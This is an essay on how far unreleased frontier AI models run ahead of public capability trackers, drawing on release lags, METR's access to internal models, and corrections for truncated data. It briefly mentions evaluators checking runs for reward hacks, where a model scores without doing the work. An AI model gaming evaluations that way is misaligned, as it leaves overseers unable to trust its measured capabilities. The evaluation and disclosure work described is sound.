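# Disclosing the capabilities of unreleased AI models, with lessons from clinical trial registration

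## Internal models, public capability trackers and trial registries

AI companies have their newest models working in-house before the public can try them, and they never release some models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that build them. An internal model is one that its developer has not released to the public, whether or not staff use it. Internal deployment means that staff use such a model, for example to write code or run research.

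Outsiders learn about AI progress largely from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A few organisations run capability trackers, which collect benchmark results and plot them over time, mostly for released models. If the best internal model is more capable than any model on the public record, the difference in capability at that date is the visibility gap.

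Release lag, a separate quantity, is the time from when a model first becomes usable inside the company to when it is released publicly. A three-month lag produces a small gap when progress is slow and a large one when progress is fast. A model that is never released has no release lag, but it can still widen the gap.

### From the end of training to release

When training ends, the developer has a working model and outsiders usually have no sign of it. Staff compare it with its predecessor and may start using it. OpenAI announced o3, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public data on AI models. If the announced and released models count as the same one, the release lag was at least 117 days, plus however long OpenAI's staff had been using o3 before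 the announcement. Between the two dates, outsiders knew that o3 existed and could read what OpenAI chose to tell them about it, but the public could not run its own tests.

A few outsiders could test models before release. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, posted its result for o3 on the day the model was released. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, so METR must have had o3 before the public did. For a non-public model, METR's staff first set up access controls. They then try the model on a few practice tasks to find suitable tools and settings, and run it six times on each task in a larger set, for a total of about a thousand runs. Reviewers check the runs for reward hacks, where a model gets the score without doing the work. During this time, the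 evaluator has results that nobody else outside the developer has.

Some developers restrict a model to chosen customers or testers before releasing it more widely. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on how developers make AI systems available, treats release as a gradient and distinguishes availability from access, since a developer may publish a whole system that many people have no means of using. The public record depends more narrowly on whether anyone who would publish test results can use the model.

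When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that reports the model's test results and safety measures. Outsiders may first learn from it about tests that the developer ran well before release.

Not every model is released, and models aren't always released in the order they were developed. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney) points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model with "gold medal-level performance" on the world's leading mathematics competition, which was still months from release. Outsiders knew about that model because OpenAI had talked about it, and would otherwise have assumed that GPT-5 was the company's best.

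### What the trackers measure and how they date it

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score per model. The method comes from the statistics of exam marking. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score of the model on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and on a benchmark with a steep slope a small gain in capability lifts the score a long way. A computer fits all these numbers together, using every score on file. Only differences between models carry meaning, so Epoch AI pins the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

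The current fit covers 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. It excludes any model with fewer than four scores. One of the 32 outside benchmarks is METR's time horizons, so the two best-known trackers are not fully independent.

Epoch AI uses release dates for its trend line. It fits a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models released from September 2024 to June 2026 that were each the best available on their release day. The line rises by 14 points a year. Epoch AI's table lists o3 in April 2025 with a score of 147. When OpenAI announced o3 about four months earlier, the best model in the table was o1, at just under 143. Using the announcement date would therefore move a gain of about four points to that earlier date.

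Epoch AI's wider database of AI models follows a looser rule. Its date field holds a model's "publication, announcement, or release date", so o3 has a December date there as well. Early access does not shift a point on the trend line either. Three of the test entries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in Epoch AI's data have "pre-release" in their version names, but they are dated 23 April 2026, the day of release.

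Epoch AI's database includes some unreleased models, but they seldom have a score. It labels models that the public cannot use "Unreleased". Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician has that label, a date in May 2026 and no ECI value. For the benchmarks it runs itself, Epoch AI reports only models that it can test. It says that PaLM and Gopher, two older Google and DeepMind models, are missing because they were "only deployed internally". Epoch AI finds models by searching publications, press releases and online news, and it aims to add major models within two weeks of release. This search would miss a model that its developer has never mentioned.

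METR's tracker measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, that the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may take much less than two hours to do a two-hour task, since models are often several times faster than people on tasks they can do. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at roughly a third and always failed at another third.

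The measure has known weaknesses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputes the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and finds that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is fairly reassuring about the trend, but less so for anyone who wants to know what one particular model can do.

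METR had also been running out of hard tasks, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Its November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update did not change which models were included, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes its evidence as coming from evaluations of public models.

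METR's chart places models by release date, and its policy is to publish an estimate once a model is public and the estimate is sound. It has made at least one exception, adding an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. That Anthropic model had not gone on general release and does not appear in Epoch AI's trend table. Released models can be missing too. For part of 2026, METR had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and it warns readers not to treat its page as "a complete record of the most capable models". Old models drop out as well. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others (METR, 2026).

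The third tracker is run by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Its Intelligence Index is a general score that, like the ECI, combines several tests. The firm also publishes narrower indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* explains that these weight each skill by how often it comes up in the field's real tasks, and that the firm runs every component benchmark itself. This keeps out scores that a developer has picked to flatter its model. But the firm needs access to a model to test it, so it can score an internal model only if the developer grants that access. Most models will get their first score at or close to release.

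METR has seen much more than its public chart shows. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) states that the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic alone, with a chart that sets unnamed models beside public ones. The forum commenter dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew that chart with only the public models, which is roughly what outsiders normally see.

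Developers can also keep their own trackers. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's method for internal use and applies it to hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, so subtracting one from the other would not give the visibility gap.

### Who relies on the trends

Forecasters are the heaviest users of public capability trackers. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged the whole field's pace by METR's doubling time for time horizons. This was around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Others convert ECI scores into time horizons and extrapolate the trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such projections far exceed what models achieve in practice. Naam calculates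 that, at an 80% success rate, the converted horizons are 33 times what OpenAI measured on real work inside the company and 41 times what Google measured. Information from inside a developer may therefore lower an outsider's estimate as well as raise it. The comparison is loose, though, because METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, as METR points out.

The charts also reach governments. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, notes that METR's chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large expert review of AI capabilities and risks. Campaigners use the chart to lobby legislators. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* calls it the most closely watched metric in AI and urges Congress to make outside evaluation compulsory. Safety staff use the numbers to assess risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*,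 which checks Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research, includes time horizons in its evidence on Claude models. Investors have an obvious interest too, now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, but there is less evidence of how much weight they give these charts.

### Missing models and missing results

Medicine faced a similar difficulty with drug trials. Companies and researchers often left unwelcome results unpublished while favourable ones reached the journals, so a doctor who read every published paper could still overestimate a drug. With public registers, the sponsor of a trial (the company or institution responsible for it) enters the plan before the trial begins. If a register lists ten trials of a drug and the journals contain six, anyone can see that four are missing and ask the sponsor about them. Registration alone does not force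 anyone to publish, and although later laws added deadlines for results, sponsors have met them unevenly.

Evidence about AI goes missing in two ways, and the comparison fits one much better than the other. Sometimes people know about the model and it has been tested, but the results stay private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a clear example. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competing developers. Readers still know that this evidence exists, roughly what it concerns and who holds it, which is the same sort of knowledge that a trial register provides about an unpublished trial.

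When a developer has never mentioned an internal model, no public list shows that its evaluation results are missing. Outsiders cannot ask for the results because they do not know the model exists. A register of evaluations would not help here unless developers also had to declare their models before release, for example at the end of training or when staff first use them.

The remedies also differ because anyone with an account can repeat a test on a released model. Epoch AI accepts that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report, so it runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards that publish results whatever the outcome. For an internal model, the developer's chosen scores may be the only ones available. Some results are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the model did, as when METR lacks the staff to test every release, and those gaps bias the record less.

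## How far internal models are ahead of released ones

The visibility gap is easier to grasp in months than in benchmark points. If a developer's staff start using a model in March, and the public gets an equally capable model from any company in June, the internal model was three months ahead in March. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a similar calculation to compare open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. It takes each open model's score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and finds the earliest date on which any closed model had scored as high. GLM-5.2, an open model that scored 51, came 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level.

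Doing the same for internal models would require dated scores, which developers seldom publish. Outsiders have to rely instead on release dates, one inspection of four companies, press reports and researchers' expectations.

Much of the writing on internal deployment doesn't address the gap between internal and released models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) counts a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. This definition is sensible for studying what AI agents do inside a company, but it also covers developers with no gap, such as one that does all its research with a model it also sells. The gap depends on unreleased models, and the paper warns that the capabilities of the most advanced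 of these may be especially difficult to assess.

### Release lags with known dates

Developers rarely publish the date staff began using a model, but Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic gave selected partners access six weeks later, on 7 April.

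For most other models, the earliest date on record is the day outside testers got access. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these dates from system cards and METR's reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so an occasional date may be wrong, though most entries quote the original document. The developer must have had a working version by the time testers got access, so each date gives a minimum lag between having the model and releasing it.

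| Model | Earliest documented date | Public release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of pretraining | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024, outside testing | 13 May 2024 | At least 10 weeks, partly during training |
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024, outside testing | 12 September 2024 | At least 9 days |
| o3 | 20 December 2024, announcement | 16 April 2025 | At least 117 days |
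| OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model | Summer 2025, announcement | Not released by 28 August 2025 | Unknown |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025, outside testing | 7 August 2025 | At least 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025, outside testing | 29 September 2025 | At least 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025, outside testing | 24 November 2025 | At least 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026, outside testing | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days |
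| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, staff use | No general release; partners from 7 April 2026 | 42 days to partner access |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026, outside testing | 23 April 2026 | At least 21 days |

GPT-4 has the longest release lag with a known end. The seven months counted from the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, are a little too long as a measure of that lag, because the model still needed further training before it was much use as an assistant. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives six months as the period in which GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI before its release. About halfway through that period, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which then ran on a weaker model. Anyone who judged OpenAI's capabilities by ChatGPT in December 2022 would therefore have underestimated them.

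Most of the later lags are much shorter, but the dates don't show that developers now release models almost as soon as they have them. Companies tend to bring in outside testers shortly before launch, when a version close to the final one is ready. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take far longer. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* adds that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used inside their companies before release, but it doesn't say for how long, so a minimum lag of 12 days could mean a true lag of two weeks or three months.

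The gaps can also overstate how long a finished model waited for release, because testers sometimes get an unfinished version. The people who tested GPT-4o had snapshots from several stages of its training, so OpenAI was still building it during some of the ten weeks in that row.

The dates for Claude Mythos Preview are the most informative because they start with its use by staff. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and nineteen days later its staff were using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as "significantly more capable", with gains above the company's earlier trend. Customers could not have seen this gap from the release date or scores of Opus 4.6.

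The gap closed in stages. On 7 April, Anthropic published the model's test results in a system card, but only a limited set of partners could use the model, and only for cybersecurity. Anthropic held it back from general release largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. METR had tested an early version in March and published its estimate in May. The documents therefore reached the public well before the model did.

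Artificial Analysis' index gives a rough upper limit on how long the public waited for an equivalent of Mythos Preview. yaroslavvb recorded that by 17 June, Claude Fable 5 led the index's closed models with a score of 60. If Fable 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, which that score alone can't establish, the public had an equivalent no more than 113 days after Anthropic's staff did.

The delay in releasing OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model has a start date but no reliable end date. Acharya and Delaney considered this long delay typical, and argued that companies increasingly have models "considerably ahead" of what the public can use. One competition result is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because a model can be far better than its predecessors at competition mathematics and no better at anything else. Staff may then have little reason to use it for their ordinary work.

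### METR's inspection of four companies

Dates can show that an unreleased model existed, but finding out how capable it was requires testing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is the broadest attempt at this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR was mainly interested in the risk from AI agents working inside the four companies, but to judge that risk it had to find out what the agents could do.

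The companies let METR read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and gave it private information about the models' capabilities, how staff used AI and the pace of progress. METR assessed companies rather than particular models, and designed the exercise so that it could repeat it at intervals, regardless of what the companies were releasing. An ordinary pre-release test happens because a release is coming, so it never covers a model that the developer plans to keep internal.

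METR evaluated both the models the companies had shared and public models, so the two could be compared. According to METR, the capability evidence included four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, which METR built with Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could do this for programs that would take a person weeks. In general, they did well on software projects where progress is easy to check, and significantly worse on tasks that called for strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent.

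METR concluded in the full report that none of the internal models was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May 2026, the day of publication. This is the strongest evidence for a small gap, but it is easy to overinterpret.

METR had access to the internal models in February and March but compared them with what the public could read about in May. It published its findings on 19 May, 92 days after the assessment began and 64 days after it ended. An internal model that was two months ahead of everything public in mid-March could have lost its lead by then. The finding is therefore consistent with a lead of roughly two or three months at the time of testing, but it makes a lead of six months or more unlikely for the models that METR saw.

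"Publicly documented" is also a wider category than "released". By 19 May, Claude Mythos Preview had been publicly documented for six weeks, although most people had no access to it. An internal model that only matched Mythos Preview would show no lead in METR's comparison, but it could still be well ahead of anything on general sale. METR's comparison is the right one for judging how far the published evidence lags behind internal models. It is less useful for judging how far the models a company's staff use are ahead of those its customers can use.

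The terms of the exercise also leave some uncertainty. Any company could withdraw before approving the use of its private information in the report, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. A company with an unusually large lead might have had good reason to do so. Companies could also have non-public details redacted or anonymized, and METR tried not to invite comparisons of their capabilities, so readers can't tell whether one company was further ahead than the others. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. METR also said that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

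### Reports and proofs from late 2026

By November 2026, sources were describing a larger gap at two of the four companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their released ones and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public. The sources also described an argument over whether to stop releasing new frontier models and keep them for internal use. Some people wanted to stop training new ones.

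This doesn't contradict METR's finding, which was about models from eight or nine months earlier. The sources also compared unreleased models with released ones, whereas METR compared them with documented ones. But the report gives no scores or dates, and when progress is fast, "far more powerful" could describe a lead of two months. Many of the sources were also alarmed about safety, which may have made them more willing than other employees to talk to a reporter. However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, as quoted, disputed that stronger models existed. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

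Mathematics gives firmer evidence, because others can check a proof without trusting the person who describes it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was more than 150 years old. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. These results show beyond reasonable doubt that the internal models can do research mathematics of the highest difficulty.

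They don't establish how far behind the released models were. To find out, someone would have to give a released model the same problem, the same computing power and the same help from mathematicians, and see whether it failed. The computing power may matter a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford's remark that AI companies run their own models with "like 10,000x more compute" than outsiders can. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, where AI improves its successors.) That figure is plainly loose, but if the general point is right, some of what looks like a better model is really the same model using more compute. A tracker that tested the model with an ordinary amount of compute would miss that part of the difference even after release.

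METR's November study of Anthropic provides evidence mainly about the pace of progress. The evidence from late 2026 on the gap between internal and released models is mostly testimony and a few striking results in one field.

### Why a company would hold a model back

Whether the gap lasts depends on what companies do with their best models. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers what companies would do with models able to contribute meaningfully to the development of frontier AI. Eleven of the researchers, who were asked in August and September 2025, worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and most of the others were academics. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six thought it would depend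 on the company or on government action, or expected a middle course such as selling a weaker version.

The study's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 researchers expecting advanced coding or research systems to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. A researcher could expect that and still expect some public release, so the narrower count of ten in 20 is the better guide to what people thought would happen to a given model.

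Neither number is very reliable as a forecast. The researchers invited 182 people and interviewed 25, whom they did not choose at random. One author developed the coding scheme alone, and an AI model sorted the answers into categories. The definition is also a problem in hindsight, because models on public sale in 2026 arguably contribute to frontier research already, so companies did release at least early forms of the kind of model in question. The reasons people gave in the interviews are more useful.

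| Reasons to keep a model internal | Interviews | Reasons to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals could use it to catch up | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and fear of copying | 6 | Business model and company culture | 6 |
| | | Value of specialised uses outside AI | 4 |
| | | Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

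The counts give the number of interviews in which a reason came up, and say nothing about how important the speaker thought it was.

Financial pressure and competition may keep the gap small. Frontier models are expensive to build, and a company that doesn't release one has to pay for it with money from elsewhere. A startup founder in the study by Field and colleagues said that AI companies need to raise "another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue to get it. A company that holds a model back also risks losing customers, for little gain, if a competitor releases an equally good one the next month. Other developers can catch up quickly. GLM-5.2, which its developer gives away, reached the level of GPT-5.4 in 3.4 months.

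Frequent releases also suggest that internal models are not far ahead of released ones. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 73 days apart. At that pace, a model held back for six months would probably be out of date before anyone could buy it. Some of the interviewees also doubted that a company could keep a secret lead for long, since employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other people have the same ideas. Another argument was that AI companies know little about most industries, so they can earn more by selling to people who do than by doing everything themselves.

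These are good reasons to release something, but they don't always require a company to release its best model. A participant in the same study expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell smaller ones made from it by distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output. A company could then keep releasing a new product every two months while its internal lead grew. Mills reports a solution from insiders that goes further, in which companies would keep their most capable models and sell outsiders products built on them, for business, science or mathematics. The companies would still earn revenue, but the gap would remain, at least for anyone who wanted to test the models directly.

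Computing power gives companies a second motive. Chips serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries, in which case the company should use it for research before selling it. The figures are illustrative, and the argument holds only while AI research is worth that much more than the other things customers would pay for. But it will hold more often as internal models get better at research.

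Once a model is public, rivals can copy it by training their own models on its answers, which is distillation without the owner's consent. A company may also fear that its model will speed up a competitor's research. This was the most common argument for secrecy in the interviews. Close competition therefore gives a company reasons both to release a model quickly and to withhold it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of the model's value lies in research and how much in ordinary products.

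Developers also hold models back for safety reasons, and the evidence for this goes beyond opinion. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, although its safety policy didn't require it to. If the sources in Mills are right, both Anthropic and OpenAI now have models they don't know how to release safely. In September 2025, the participants in Field and colleagues' study talked mostly about competition and computing power. Caution about who might misuse a model came up in only some of the six interviews about security.

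Safety concerns won't necessarily widen the gap between internal and released models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow more time for security. A delay at that stage postpones both internal and public progress. The gap would shrink if a company stopped training while it made its existing models safe to release, but it would grow if the company kept training while releases waited. The debate Mills describes suggests that companies haven't settled which they will do.

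The forces that kept the gap small look weaker than they did in early 2026. Companies still have a financial incentive to release models, but they have found ways to sell limited or restricted access, and a leading company has set a precedent by holding a model back for safety reasons. Close competition is the main limit on the gap. Competition would no longer limit it if the leading companies all held models back at once, or if one got well ahead of the rest.

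### An estimate in months

A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that the best internal model is two to six months ahead of the best generally released one in overall capability. The low end is based on METR's comparison from the spring and on the six weeks that passed before even selected partners could use Mythos Preview. The high end is based on GPT-4, which OpenAI had for about six months before releasing it. o3 falls between them, with about four months from announcement to release, and so does Mythos Preview if Fable 5 was its equal. The very short lags in the table have little effect on the range because they are only minimums.

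The upper half of the range is more likely than the lower. Employees describe a large difference, unreleased models have produced results that would have seemed remarkable a year earlier, and Anthropic and OpenAI both say that safety may slow their releases. But all the evidence that can be dated comes from before the summer of 2026, so this is a judgement about direction, and a lead of more than six months is possible. The range also assumes that the public eventually gets an equivalent model. If either company decided never to release its best models, its lead would grow until a competitor released something as capable.

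## How missing models distort a capability trend

If a developer's unreleased models stay a constant few months ahead of its released ones, a trend line based on public models has the right slope but sits too low. If the lead grows or shrinks, the slope is wrong as well.

### Steady and changing lags

Let C(t) be the capability of the best internal model at time t, and suppose it rises at a steady rate r. Let L be the release lag. The best public model today is the one that was the best internal model L ago, so public capability is

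P(t) = C(t − L)

If L is constant, this equals C(t) − rL, so the public line runs parallel to the internal one, rL below it. Epoch AI's trend line for the ECI rises 14 points a year, which would also be the internal rate if the lag were constant. A four-month lag would then put the public line about 4.7 points below the internal one. That gap is larger than the uncertainty in a typical leading score. The 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, extends about three points either way. A forecaster who uses the public line to predict when AI will reach some level gets the date for public models, and internal models reach that level L earlier.

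Now suppose the lag grows by g months for every month that passes, so that L = L₀ + gt. The slope of the public line becomes

r(1 − g)

If the lag grows from two months to eight over a year, g is 6/12, or 0.5, and the visible slope is half the true one. Internal capability rises by 14 points, but the public record shows a rise of only 7, so the gap between them grows by 7 points. The table gives this case and three others, all with an internal rate of 14 points a year.

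| Lag over one year | Points hidden at the start | Points hidden at the end | Visible slope (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 4 months | 4.7 | 4.7 | 14 |
| Grows from 2 to 8 months | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7 |
| Grows from 2 to 14 months | 2.3 | 16.3 | 0 |
| Shrinks from 8 to 2 months | 9.3 | 2.3 | 21 |

The third row shows what happens if companies stop releasing better models. The last row looks like an acceleration, although nothing inside the companies has sped up.

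Most of the acceleration in AI capabilities since 2024 must have been real, rather than an effect of companies releasing their models sooner. Epoch AI found that ECI progress went from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. For a steady internal rate of 8 points a year to look like 15, the lag before release would have to shrink by almost 0.9 months every month. The faster pace continued until at least June 2026, so the lag would have had to fall by nearly two years in total. Even if the typical lag had fallen from seven months, as long as GPT-4's, to nothing, that would account for fewer than 5 of the roughly 15 extra points gained over that period.

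A shrinking lag before release can make progress look faster only until the lag reaches zero. A growing lag has no such limit, so it can hide progress for as long as companies keep holding models back.

Lags that vary randomly between models also flatten the line slightly, because they scatter the points horizontally. The release dates of the 13 models on Epoch AI's line have a standard deviation of about six months. If their lags had a standard deviation of two months, the fitted slope would be about a tenth too low.

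The formulas also treat progress as smooth, but it comes in jumps. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag should produce a gap of only 4.7 points. Part of the difference is probably because closed models improved faster than their trend that spring, from about 156 in early February to almost 162 in late April. Internal models may also have improved faster than usual, in which case 4.7 points would be too low an estimate for a four-month lag.

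### The effect on time horizons

METR's time horizons grow by doubling, so a lag hides a multiple of the horizon instead of a fixed number of points. If the horizon doubles every d months, the best internal model's horizon is longer than the best public one's by a factor of

2^(L/d)

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, a compromise between 3 months for models released in 2025 and 4 months for models from 2024 and 2025 together. At that pace, a five-month lag means the best internal model's time horizon would be about 2.7 times that of the best public model, or about 16 hours if the public model's were 6. This factor depends heavily on the doubling time. It falls to 2.2 with the 135-day doubling time that ryan_greenblatt used, and to 1.6 with METR's original estimate of seven months.

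If the lag before outsiders see a new model's capabilities grows by g months each month, a true doubling time of d months appears to them as d/(1 − g). If the lag had grown from two months to eight in a year, a true doubling time of 3.5 months would have looked like 7, and outsiders would have seen no change from METR's original trend.

These errors are large compared with others in the same measure. METR (2026) found that other reasonable ways of fitting its curve lowered recent 50% time horizons by up to 35%. If public models lag internal ones by just over two months, the difference between their time horizons is about that large. The choice of curve also affects internal and public models in much the same way, so a better curve would change both figures but leave most of the gap between them.

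### Recent models with long lags

Using these formulas requires knowing the lag, and averaging the lags of released models underestimates it. Suppose a company finishes four models on the same day. It releases three of them after 2, 4 and 8 months, and never releases the fourth. An outsider who calculates the average lag at month 5 can count only the first two models and gets 3 months. At month 9 the average is 4.7 months, though the company hasn't changed its behaviour, and no later average will include the unreleased model.

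This is right truncation, the bias that arises when cases enter the data only after a delay, so that recent cases with long delays are missing. Epidemiologists have studied it closely because it affects the early data in every epidemic. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in the data only if they died within 16 days, and someone who fell ill on 31 March only if they died within 5. The average time from symptoms to death therefore looks too short, especially for the most recent cases.

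The error can be big enough to affect policy. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimated the time from infection to symptoms from 65 early COVID-19 cases in Wuhan. The mean was 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 with one. A larger set of cases, collected up to 9 February 2020, gave a corrected mean of 4.84, so the first correction had worked well. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, note that a quarantine meant to catch 99% of cases would last 10 days based on the uncorrected estimate and 14 based on the corrected one. They add that truncation can halve the estimated mean when an epidemic is growing fast and delays are long, because most cases are recent. The same would apply to AI if developers were finishing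 more models each year.

Truncation also makes lags seem to be getting shorter. Among models finished last month, outsiders can see only those released in less than a month. Someone who believed this apparent trend would wrongly conclude that shrinking lags were making progress look faster than it was.

Trackers add a delay of their own. According to the update log on METR's results page, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart 15 days after release, but took 77 days to add Gemini 3 Pro. Late results leave the newest part of the chart incomplete, though they don't move any points, because the chart plots models by release date. At the start of January 2026, the chart was missing Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both already public.

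Sometimes outsiders know that a model exists but not when it will come out, as with OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model in August 2025. Statisticians call this right censoring, and it is much easier to deal with than truncation. The analyst knows that the lag is longer than the time elapsed so far, and standard methods for survival data can use that fact. Charniga and colleagues warn that leaving such cases out has the same effect as truncation. A developer could therefore make the lag easier to estimate just by announcing that it had finished a model and when, without giving any scores.

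Outsiders have no data on models they have never heard of. Seaman and colleagues show that nobody can tell from truncated data what share of delays are longer than the period of observation. In theory, it could be anything from none to nearly all. At month 5 in the example, the company with two visible releases could have finished two models or twenty. Even a curve that fits the known lags perfectly can't resolve this, because nobody can check it against the long ones. Seaman and colleagues also warn that delays may fall into two groups, for instance if ventilators keep some very ill patients alive for a long time. Models that a company holds back for safety reasons could form a similar second group, and outsiders couldn't estimate their delays from the ordinary releases.

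### When companies hold back the strongest models

So far we have assumed that the lag doesn't depend on how capable a model is. In practice, companies have the most reason to hold back their best models.

Suppose companies decide not to release any model above a certain level of capability until they have better safeguards. The public line rises to that level and goes flat, while internal capability continues to rise by 14 points a year. To outsiders, this looks just like diminishing returns in AI research. When the safeguards are ready and the companies release the models they held back, the public line jumps, and outsiders see a sudden breakthrough even though the progress took many months.

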